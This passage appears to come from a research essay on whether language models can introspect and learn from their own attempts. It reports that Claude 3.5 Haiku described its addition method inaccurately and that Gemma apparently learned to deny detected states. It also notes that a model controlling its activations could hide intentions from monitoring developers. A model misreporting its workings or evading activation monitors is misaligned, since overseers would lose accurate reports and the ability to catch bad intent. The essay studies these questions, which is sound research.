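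The researchers then added "prompt manipulation" as a third answer and made each kind of trial equally common. Llama's accuracy fell to near chance because it answered "injection" too often. Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen2.5-72B, which had detected almost nothing in the simpler test, reported either kind of manipulation at most 7.7% of the time and did not distinguish between them.

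These results may not apply to Claude, whose activations outsiders cannot alter. The injection method also differed. Llama did best when the researchers injected the concept at layer 2 of 80, though they also tried later layers. A change made that early passes through almost the whole network, much as a change in the text would, so it may be especially hard to distinguish from odd text.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined studies in which models seemed to read their own activations. In one, Ji-An and colleagues computed labels from a model's activations as it read about right and wrong actions. They showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new ones. It did well, but it could have done so by working out that the labels roughly meant "ethical" and "unethical". Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before using them to find the pattern in the activations. The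 new labels still came from the activations but no longer matched the sentences' meaning. Accuracy fell nearly to what the models would have achieved by always guessing the more common label.

In another study, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had models read a statement that contradicted something they had learned, for example that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly the activations favoured each belief, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the models to predict the level. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only the two names "France" and "Rome", in the form in which they enter the network:

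| What to predict | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy | Always guessing the most common level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, learned belief | 46% | 50% | 42% |
| Llama 3 70B, contradictory belief | 54% | 55% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, learned belief | 48% | 57% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B, contradictory belief | 42% | 50% | 57% |

The classifier learned from 450 examples while the models had only 30, so the comparison is uneven. But the classifier's result shows that the names alone contain enough information to explain the models' modest success, without assuming that the models have any access to their own states.

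The criticism of the injection experiments is less damaging. Singh and colleagues accept that a model that passes the original two-answer test has privileged access, because someone who sees only the text cannot know when a researcher has altered the activations. Their three-answer test also requires the model to identify the cause of an unusual state, but a person can know that a tune is stuck in her head without knowing where she heard it. They also expect that some prompts would produce nearly the same activations as an injection, in which case even a perfect monitor could not tell the two apart.

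However, this reply supports only a modest claim. If a model can detect an anomaly but not its cause, then its explanation that someone injected a thought comes from the prompt.

### How a model detects an injection

Defenders can also point to evidence about the mechanism. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (March 2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injections of 500 different words. "Gate" features normally push the model to answer "No". Earlier in the network, a very large number of "evidence carrier" features each respond to disturbances along particular directions. When these are active, they suppress the gates, and the model can answer "Yes".

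To test this, the researchers reset the top 200 gates to their normal values during injections, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from an injection into a run without one, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the gates had less effect on naming. When the researchers wrote the beginning of the reply so that the model only had to supply the word, resetting the gates lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detecting a thought and naming it therefore seem to depend on largely different mechanisms.

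Detection also isn't just the result of some injections pushing the model towards "Yes". The researchers took pairs of words that the model detected well and injected the difference between their patterns in both directions. If one direction simply promoted "Yes", the opposite direction should not, but the model detected both directions in 23.3% of the pairs.

The base version of Gemma reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, first became able to tell the difference when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse replies. But post-training may also teach models to suppress reports of what they detect. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that the model had learned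 to deny having thoughts.

This is the kind of evidence the strictest standard requires, since the researchers found partly separate machinery and disrupted the reports by disabling it. Singh and colleagues reply that the machinery may still be an ordinary anomaly detector. Lindsey also points out that models never encounter injections in training, so the mechanism must have developed for some other purpose. If it developed to detect odd text, disabling the gates should also make the model worse at noticing odd text.

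### Disowning words

Lindsey also tested whether models use their internal states without being asked to introspect. He showed a model a sentence such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall" and asked what word came to mind, but he wrote the reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word, it usually answered that the word was an accident.

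The model could have given this answer just because "bread" did not fit. Lindsey therefore repeated the test, but injected the pattern for "bread" while the model read the sentence, before the reply appeared. The model then tended to say it had meant to write the word, and sometimes made up a reason for choosing it. Injecting the pattern after the reply did not have a similar effect. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1.

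Lindsey concludes that these models check a reply against their earlier activations, which represent what they had intended to say. The injection might instead have made "bread" seem to fit the sentence, although the models could still copy the sentence correctly. Either way, the models' answers depended on activations that a reader of the conversation could not see. The people who defended a photograph they had not chosen made a similar mistake, though no one had tampered with their memory of the choice.

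The best layer for this effect was just over halfway through Opus 4.1, earlier than the best layer for noticing injected thoughts. Lindsey therefore suspects that models have several narrow mechanisms for introspection instead of a general ability to inspect themselves.

### Changing one's own activations

People can also direct their thoughts, at least to some extent. Lindsey asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". The pattern for "aquariums" was stronger when he told them to think about it, but still slightly above normal when he told them not to. In Opus 4.1, the pattern faded by the last layer, so it had little effect on what the model wrote. Lindsey suggests that this may use the same mechanism that prepares a model to talk about a topic.

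*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, in which models were not told what to think about. A model repeated one sentence for 50 turns and tried to maximise a score. The score was based on its activations, for example on how positive they were, but the model was not told this. If the model could control its activations, they should have become more positive when positivity earned a high score and more negative when negativity did. But in the example results, they became more positive in both cases, and even when the scores were random.

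Aoki and colleagues found some significant effects across four models and three sets of sentences, but these were small and inconsistent. The models may have lacked control over their activations, or they may have been unable to work out from the scores what to change. The difference matters for safety, because a model that could control its activations might be able to hide bad intentions from developers who monitor those activations.

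### How a model explains a sum

Models can also get an answer right but wrongly describe how they got it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, who found the planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also examined how it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum's approximate size, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

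This explanation fails even the loosest standard, because it does not accurately describe the process. The model probably learned it from people, who often explain addition this way. Training rewarded the model for adding correctly and for explaining addition as people do, but did not check whether the explanation matched the model's own method.

People make the same kind of mistake. Karmiloff-Smith mentions children who recited principles of arithmetic that their own methods violated. A person who describes carrying the 1 might be remembering a method she used before she could add automatically, but there is no evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku ever added that way internally.

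### Is there anyone to introspect?

Some philosophers would not call any of these reports introspection, however accurate they were. Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that introspection takes time and requires a subject who persists throughout. Computers in different data centres may handle different parts of a conversation with a language model. The Assistant may seem to persist, but so does the character who writes a fictional diary, and nobody thinks the character really introspects.

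Comșa and Shanahan offer a partial reply. They accept that a model could read another model's conversation and continue as if it had been the one speaking, so they ask for the text and the self-report in a single response, which they treat as the work of a single entity. The injection experiments strengthen this reply because models sometimes report an injection in their first few words. If introspection can be that brief, it does not require a subject who lasts for a whole conversation. Moving the computation to another data centre does not change the policy either, if the weights and the text stay the same.

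Zakharova's second objection concerns how a self-report refers to its subject. Someone who feels a pain can be wrong about its cause, but it makes little sense for her to wonder whether the pain she feels is hers. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker considered this immunity to error about whose state it is essential to introspection. A model that infers its temperature from a sentence it wrote lacks this immunity, because the sentence would support the same conclusion about any other model that had written it.

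The best reply is that a model which detects an injection is responding to a change in the activations that produce its answer, not to text that another system could have written. But the model can still attribute the state to the wrong subject. At many layers, an injection into Qwen made it just as likely to say that another model had received one as to say that it had itself. This looks like the kind of mistake that Shoemaker thought introspection ruled out, although it could also come from Qwen's tendency to say yes.

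Zakharova also objects that monitoring and controlling one's own states is too common to count as introspection. A laptop that slows down when it overheats does both. If the strictest standard requires a system to represent its own computations, it excludes the laptop, but it leaves open whether introspection also requires a subject.

### Which standard to use

A self-report does not have to meet any of these standards to help predict what a model will do. If a model correctly predicts that it will give in to pushback, the prediction is useful even if the model inferred it from what it knows about other AI assistants. A developer should compare such predictions with other evidence, such as the model's past behavior, and use whichever is most accurate.

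Trusting a model's testimony requires more. Suppose a developer asks whether someone has altered the model's activations, and she has no easy way to check. The answer is informative only if it would have been different had the activations been different. If an outsider could find out just as cheaply and reliably, she has no special reason to ask the model. The second standard is therefore the relevant one, but she also needs to know how often the model is wrong. If it detects 20% of injections, never raises a false alarm, and half of all trials contain an injection, a "yes" is conclusive. After a "no", the probability of an injection is still

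(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44

which is only slightly below the original 0.5. In addition, a model that can detect a state may have learned to deny it, as Gemma seems to have done, or may have some reason to mislead her.

The strictest standard matters most for claims about minds. According to higher-order theories of consciousness, a mental state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in that state. If one of these theories is right, evidence of a second-order process in a language model would bear on whether it is conscious. On theories that require a biological body or brain, the same evidence might not matter. Lindsey advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from his experiments, partly because these theories were developed for brains and nobody knows how to apply them to language models.

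## Whether language models can learn from their own attempts

A basketball player who knows that she drops her elbow can raise it on the next shot. A language model might likewise notice what went wrong in an attempt, represent the problem in a form it can use, and do better next time. Models can improve within a conversation, by reading notes from past attempts, or through further training. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from a model's own understanding of what it did, because people and other programs often do much of the judging of attempts and diagnosing of errors.

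### Where a network's learning ends

In 1987 the psychologist James McClelland presented a small neural network that had learned to predict which way a balance scale would tip. Like children's predictions, the network's depended at first on the number of weights on each side and only later also on their distance from the middle. McClelland recalls that Karmiloff-Smith, who was in the audience, told him afterwards that he had dealt with implicit knowledge but left out redescription, which mattered more to her. In the 1993 article that Abrahamsen answered, she and the philosopher Andy Clark argued that the implicit knowledge a network has when it finishes learning is the kind people start from when they redescribe a skill.

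McClelland partly agrees, accepting that standard networks do not explicitly represent or manipulate their own knowledge, but he describes work by Andrew Lampinen that comes closer. In Lampinen's system, a pattern of activations specifies the weights of a network that plays a game. The pattern represents the playing network's knowledge, and another network can transform it. After learning to turn winning strategies into losing ones for some games, the system could do the same for others. But McClelland notes that Lampinen set up this process himself, whereas a child redescribes her skills without anyone arranging it.

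An older program, HACKER, did examine its own failures. Gerald Sussman wrote it at MIT in the early 1970s to plan how to stack toy blocks. When it had to put block A on B and B on C, lifting one block at a time, HACKER treated the two goals as separate. It put A on B, then found that it had to take A off again to move B. It matched this to a known type of bug, in which preparing for one goal undoes another, and swapped the steps. It then stored a general "critic" that checked later plans for the same pattern before HACKER ran them. HACKER had learned something about its own planning, but Sussman had supplied the types of bug and the repairs.

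Language models can discuss almost any kind of mistake without such a list. Recent doubts about them are mostly about whether they can retain what they learn and build on it.

### Three reasons for doubt

In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that people are useful workers mainly because they build up context, "interrogate their own failures" and make small improvements as they practise. His premises are that most jobs require skills a worker can learn only on that job, and that a model has no good way to keep what it learns after a session ends.

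A model can leave written notes, but Patel thinks notes lose too much. He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the student's first mistake and gives the next student written advice. However good the advice became, no student could play well just from reading it. He also found that after the coding agent Claude Code summarised a long session, it would undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for the improvement.

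In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel added that AI companies were paying to train models to use browsers and spreadsheets, which would be pointless if models could soon learn such skills on the job. He acknowledged the objection that teaching a common skill once may be cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it, but he thought this would not work for the many small skills that differ between workplaces. His example was a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. A company could train a model to do this, but the model would need new training for every laboratory that prepared its slides differently.

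The saxophone is an unusually hard case for written notes, since so much office work already consists of text. The online essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that short notes, detailed documentation and a long context window could be enough for most practical purposes. Suppose a model can read a million tokens at once, needs half of them for its current task, and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each of ten tasks a day. The notes would fill the remaining space in

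500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

By then its developer might have released a better model that could shorten the notes and carry on. The essay only sketches this idea and does not test it.

Other critics doubt that a model can learn how to learn by imitating learners. Suppose a program gets better at the video game Breakout over a million weight updates, and an imitator trains on a record of its moves. The imitator may learn to play as well as the program does anywhere in the record. But if the imitator's weights are then fixed, it can keep improving as the program would only if its activations can have the same effect as many further weight updates. A forward pass has a limited number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps that each depend on the last. The critics conclude that imitation can teach a model what a learner has learned, but not how to keep learning.

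A model that writes can partly get around this limit, because it can explain a new idea to itself and then build on the explanation. The critics answer that the model has to interpret the explanation from scratch in every forward pass. They suggest training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it a textbook on the subject. They predict that it would fail at problems that go beyond the book, but nobody had run this experiment when they proposed it. They also leave open whether a model could keep learning if training kept updating its weights.

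A third doubt is that language models rarely get information about the effects of their outputs. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) compares language models with animals under a theory called active inference. In this theory, an animal constantly predicts what it will sense, then reduces its errors by changing its predictions or acting on the world. A language model also acts on the world, since people carry out its plans and publish its text, but it mostly does not receive the results as input.

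Kulveit and colleagues imagine a person who sees only the feeds from dozens of security cameras and has to find herself in them. Knowing her hair colour would help, but she could also wave her hand and look for the person who waves. They expect models to become more self-aware as their outputs feed back into their training. Such feedback could occur when developers train a new model on web pages that an earlier one wrote, when they fine-tune a model on its own conversations, or when a model's weights change continuously as it works. Kulveit said in AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024) that this feedback loop was "not really closed, or at least not really fast".

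A coding agent can now run its program, read the error message and try again, so it sees some effects of its actions during a session. Kulveit and colleagues count such cases as a minimal version of the loop, because the experience does not change the model's weights. Even if it did, the model might learn no more about itself than an outsider would, as happened when Blandfort and Pawar gave models records of their own actions. But the person who waves does so to find something out, and those models did not choose their recorded actions for that purpose.

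### Correcting an answer

In the simplest kind of learning from an attempt, a model rereads and revises its answer within one conversation. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no outside information about the answer, such as a test result or web search. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks this way.

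Reviewing an answer can even make a model less accurate. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, h the share of right answers that the review spoils, and r the share of wrong answers that it repairs. The accuracy afterwards is

a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, spoils 10% of its right answers and repairs 20% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy falls to

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

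If someone tells the model which answers are wrong, it can leave the right ones alone and repair 20% of the others, which raises its accuracy from 0.8 to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. The improvement comes from someone else finding the mistakes, not from the model getting better at repairing them. The model may struggle to find its mistakes alone for the same reason it made them. Kadavath and colleagues found that models judged their own answers less accurately than those of smaller models.

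More recent results are less negative. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports considerable gains, especially on complex tasks, both with and without outside resources, though the gains were steadier with them. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* argues that whether self-correction helps depends on the task, so researchers should stop asking whether it works in general. One reason to expect this, based on the formula, is that a model has more to gain from a review when it starts with many wrong answers that it can repair.

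Reviewing the task before the answer may also help models correct themselves. In *Beyond Output Critique* (2026), models first write an abstract description of the problem, then use it to guide their revision, which helped large models correct themselves. Small models, which struggle to produce useful feedback, corrected themselves more reliably with descriptions written by larger models than with their own critiques.

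*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) tested whether small models could fix their reasoning after seeing the correct answer, which should make the flaw easier to find. Longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy, both in ordinary models and in those trained to reason. The extra length may not have caused the mistakes, because a model may write more when a problem is hard.

All of these tasks have fairly clear right answers. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) gave eight models a more open task, which was to supply questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test. Every question in this test has a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? People tend to answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

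In half of the sessions the models had to invent four questions, and in the other half they had to find four existing trick questions not already in the test. When a question broke the rules, the model explained the failure, wrote itself advice and tried again. It replaced only the questions that had failed, so its score could not go down.

This makes a second try look useful even if the model learns nothing from the first. If a question passes with probability p and a replacement has the same chance, the expected score after one replacement is p + (1 − p)p. The last column gives this rough benchmark:

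| Task | Passed at first | Passed after reflection | Expected from a second try alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent questions | 17% | 28% | 31% |
| Find questions | 29% | 60% | 49% |
| Both | 23% | 44% | 41% |

Reflection seems to have helped when the models looked for existing questions, but not when they had to invent new ones. Weatherhead and colleagues also had models simply try again, which worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. The third kind, an explanation of the failure, did somewhat better than retrying, though the difference was not significant within most of the models.

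When a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as the first 85% of the time. A few kinds of failure were so common that chance alone would produce a match about 75% of the time, so the models did tend to repeat their mistakes, but less than the 85% figure suggests. In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini submitted a well-known riddle about lily pads and wrongly said it was not in the test. On its second attempt, it submitted the same riddle with the same explanation. Weatherhead and colleagues note that models can list the test's original questions when asked, so o4-mini probably had the knowledge it needed but did not apply it.

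Models marketed for their reasoning ability gained no more from reflection than the others. However, all eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and the three language models that marked the questions agreed only moderately with human markers.

### Turning attempts into lessons

To use what it has learned in a new conversation, a model needs a record that outlasts the old one. Many AI agents now have such a record, and they learn from it in a loop. Suppose an agent maintains a company's billing software:

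1. **Attempt.** The agent writes a report that adds up each customer's invoices by month.
2. **Judge.** A test fails because an invoice from March appears under April.
3. **Summarise.** The agent finds that the company issued the invoice in New York at 9 p.m. on 31 March, which the database recorded as 1 a.m. on 1 April in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). It writes "Times in this database are in UTC. Convert them to the customer's time zone before grouping by date."
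4. **Store.** The surrounding program saves the note in a library.
5. **Retrieve.** Weeks later, someone asks for a chart of daily sign-ups. The program finds the note and adds it to the agent's context, and the agent converts the times before it draws the chart.

The model's weights stay the same throughout. Its behaviour changes because the note is now part of the situation s in its policy π(a|s). The note has to be general enough to apply to sign-ups as well as invoices, but specific enough to act on. "Move this invoice to March" would not help with the chart, and "be careful with dates" would not tell the agent what to do.

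This note describes the database, not the agent. In Piaget's terms, it is closer to empirical abstraction, because anyone who looked at the recorded times could have learned the same thing. A note such as "I group dates before checking how the times are stored" would describe the agent's own way of working, and it might help with another company's database. Studies usually measure whether lessons and skills improve performance, without separating those about the environment from those about the agent.

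A language model needs some self-knowledge to write a good note, even one about a database. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that the model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy of itself would not, then predict how the copy would respond to the note. A note about converting times, for example, wastes space if the copy already converts them correctly. The essay suggests training models to write better notes by scoring how well fresh copies use them on similar and unrelated tasks, with a penalty for length. This could improve the notes without giving the model an explicit representation of its own knowledge.

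Early comparisons suggest that models are poor at writing instructions for themselves. In this research, a skill is a document that tells an agent how to do a certain kind of task, sometimes with code to run. *SkillsBench* (2026) compared agents that had skills written by people, skills written by the agent, or no skills. The agent wrote its skills in one session and used them in a new one. In three setups, the agents' own skills lowered the success rate by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points, while skills written by people raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

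*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a smaller average loss on the same benchmark, 1.3 points, for skills that models wrote themselves. The people who wrote the other skills may have known things about the tasks that the agents did not, so the comparison does not show that people learn better from the same experience. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) also found that some of the human-written skills in SkillsBench covered things that agents could already do, and that agents rarely used others.

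*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) tested model-written skills for preparing data, extracting it, analysing it and reporting the results. No version of the skills performed reliably better than the task prompt alone, and success rates differed by only 1.2 points across the versions. In 1,512 further runs, the skills did about as well as irrelevant text of the same length and format. We would expect this if the skills contained only general advice, which the model reading them may already know. A lesson needs to contain something the model learned from its attempts.

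In *SkillAxe*, Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2026) had models diagnose and rewrite skills they had written. The system checks whether a skill improves the work, whether agents use it at the right time and follow it, and whether it covers the different ways to solve a task. If an agent does not follow the skill, the system tries to work out whether the skill or the agent was at fault. It needs no correct answers or ready-made tests. On SkillsBench, the revised skills closed 47–67% of the gap between the models' original skills and those written by people.

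The strongest evidence for learning from past attempts comes from SkillAxe's test on spreadsheet tasks. SkillAxe used records of earlier attempts to build a library of 22 skills, and the success rate rose from 16% to 52%. The model could therefore extract much useful information from its record. But the researchers supplied the four checks, much as Sussman supplied HACKER's types of bug. The lessons may also have been mostly about spreadsheets. To test whether the model knew its own weaknesses particularly well, researchers could give the same records to another model and compare the two libraries.

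It is harder to write a library of skills without knowing what tasks it will be used for. *SkillGenBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this separately from writing a skill for a task the model had already seen. Reusable skills were difficult to produce, and results varied greatly between models and methods. The models drew the skills from software and documents rather than from their own attempts, so the study tests abstraction but not self-knowledge.

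A high score on later tasks does not prove that an agent learned from earlier ones, since it might have done just as well at the start. In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a 2026 talk, Asawa describes a benchmark that measures an agent's initial ability separately from its improvement, then changes the environment to see whether the improvement lasts. For example, if the billing company started storing local times, the agent would convert them wrongly unless it noticed that its old note about UTC was no longer true.

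### Changing the weights

Training can make what a model learns last without a note. In reinforcement learning, a typical update to the weights θ after the model takes action a in situation s is

Δθ = η(R − b)∇ log π(a|s)

where R is the score, b is the average score and η is the size of the step. The last term is the direction in which changing the weights would make the action more probable. If the score is above average, the update moves the weights that way, and if it is below average, it moves them the other way.

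This formula does not record why an attempt failed. Suppose one version of the billing report fails because of the time zones and another because of a misspelled word in the code. If both score zero, the update uses those scores but not the reasons for them. Over thousands of attempts, versions without either fault will score better, so the model can learn to avoid both without anyone diagnosing them.

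But the action can include written reasoning. If the model often writes "these times might be in UTC" before it succeeds, training will make that thought more likely too. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to look for its own mistakes. Training still reinforces whatever preceded success, without checking whether the thought correctly explains the model's earlier failures.

STaR, a method from 2022, trains a model on its own reasoning. The model attempts many problems, a program keeps the reasoning that led to right answers, and fine-tuning on this reasoning produces a better model for the next round. If the model cannot solve a problem, it gets the answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. *Position* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that the model does not assess its own abilities or progress at any stage. The surrounding program decides which of the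 model's examples it learns from. Because the program checks only the answer, it may also keep bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

Training can also turn a note into a habit. Let c be a note, such as the one about UTC, that leads the model to behave well in situation s. Researchers can adjust the model without the note, π_new, until it behaves as the old model did with the note, for instance by reducing

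KL(π_old(·|c, s) ‖ π_new(·|s))

where KL is the same measure of distance between distributions as before. This is called context distillation. It resembles the change that Conway-Smith describes in people, who begin by following an explicit instruction and eventually act without thinking of it. If the model had written the note after examining its own attempts, its diagnosis would have helped to change its weights.

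In a recent essay, *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen calls the combination of notes, retrieval and this kind of distillation promising, but doubts that developers can distil every useful context. He argues that forgetting old tasks when trained on new ones, a long-standing worry about neural networks, is a much smaller problem in large pretrained models, and that their greater weakness is in building on what they have learned. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts can learn the next one faster and may understand the earlier ones better afterwards. Lampinen thinks language models still do this less well, though he notes that they have recently appeared to produce new insights without learning in this way.

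Others expect more from continuous training. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed want agents to keep learning from their own experience, and Sutton considers forgetting "totally curable". *AI potrafi poprawić samą siebie. To może zmienić przyszłość sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), on the Polish technology site Benchmark.pl, describes a new open language model that can analyse its errors and modify its own parameters. To show that the analysis matters, researchers would have to compare such a model with one trained just as much on the same tasks but without analysing its errors.

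### Who makes the abstraction?

Whether language models improve themselves depends partly on what we count as part of the system. Koch (2026) points out in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* that a model trained by an outside program does not modify itself. If we count the training program as part of the system, the larger system does modify itself, but the model has no more control than before. Koch also distinguishes blind self-modification from reflexive self-modification, in which the system represents what it is changing and that representation helps cause the change.

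| Process | What judges the attempt | What forms the lesson | Who designed the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACKER | HACKER, by running its plan | HACKER, from a list of bug types | Sussman |
| Revising an answer alone | The model | The model | The people who wrote the instructions |
| Keeping notes | Tests, users or the model | The model | The agent's developers |
| STaR | A program that checks answers | No explicit lesson | Researchers |

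An agent that writes "I group dates before checking how the times are stored" in its notes and then changes that habit meets Koch's standard for reflexive self-modification, if the notes count as part of the agent. A reinforcement learning update is not guided by a representation of the fault unless the model's own reasoning contains one.

Liu and van der Schaar argue that agents will need to take over more of this process to keep improving. Fixed learning procedures suit particular tasks and levels of ability. An agent that keeps improving will meet new kinds of task, and may also become better at solving problems than at checking its solutions. People would then have to keep redesigning the procedure, which would slow progress. Liu and van der Schaar conclude that the agent needs its own metacognition, meaning that it has to know what it can do, decide what and how to learn, and judge whether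 its way of learning is working.

They compare this to an athlete who takes up a new sport. She may know that she has endurance but lacks agility, plan her practice accordingly, and find a coach when practising alone stops helping. She needs much less than the complete self-description that Zhang and colleagues think self-improvement requires.

Liu and van der Schaar's best example is Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Voyager keeps track of what it can do, chooses its next task and stores each new skill as code. It outperformed versions that were given a plan to follow, including a plan designed by an expert. However, it uses the same learning method for every task and never checks whether another would work better. Liu and van der Schaar found few if any agents that adapt how they learn, and acknowledge that their hypothesis still needs systematic tests.

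A fixed procedure might also achieve more than Liu and van der Schaar expect if it is general enough. The formula for reinforcement learning stays the same whether a model is learning to write code or play a game, although people still have to supply the tasks and scores. Giving an agent more control over its learning could make that learning worse if the agent misjudges its own abilities. The overconfident models in Barkan and colleagues' experiments, for example, might not choose anything to practise. Liu and van der Schaar favour sharing control between people and agents, partly because an agent left alone could get stuck or develop goals that people do not want.

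People don't learn skills entirely on their own, so it would be unfair to require a model to do so. Cleary and colleagues had to teach their students how to examine their free throws, and Vygotsky thought that children learn to direct themselves by first following adults. For the argument about human skills to apply to a language model, the model must represent its own skill in a form it can use, with or without help from others, and that representation must help to change the skill.

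Some parts of the argument seem to apply to language models. Like the children who crawled, Claude 3.5 Haiku could do something it described wrongly. The spreadsheet experiment shows that agents can also write lessons that change their later behaviour. But practice alone can sometimes make a skill explicit in a network, as it did in Atkinson and colleagues' model.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that the lessons represent the model's own policy. They seem to be useful mostly because they contain knowledge of the task, which an outsider can also have.
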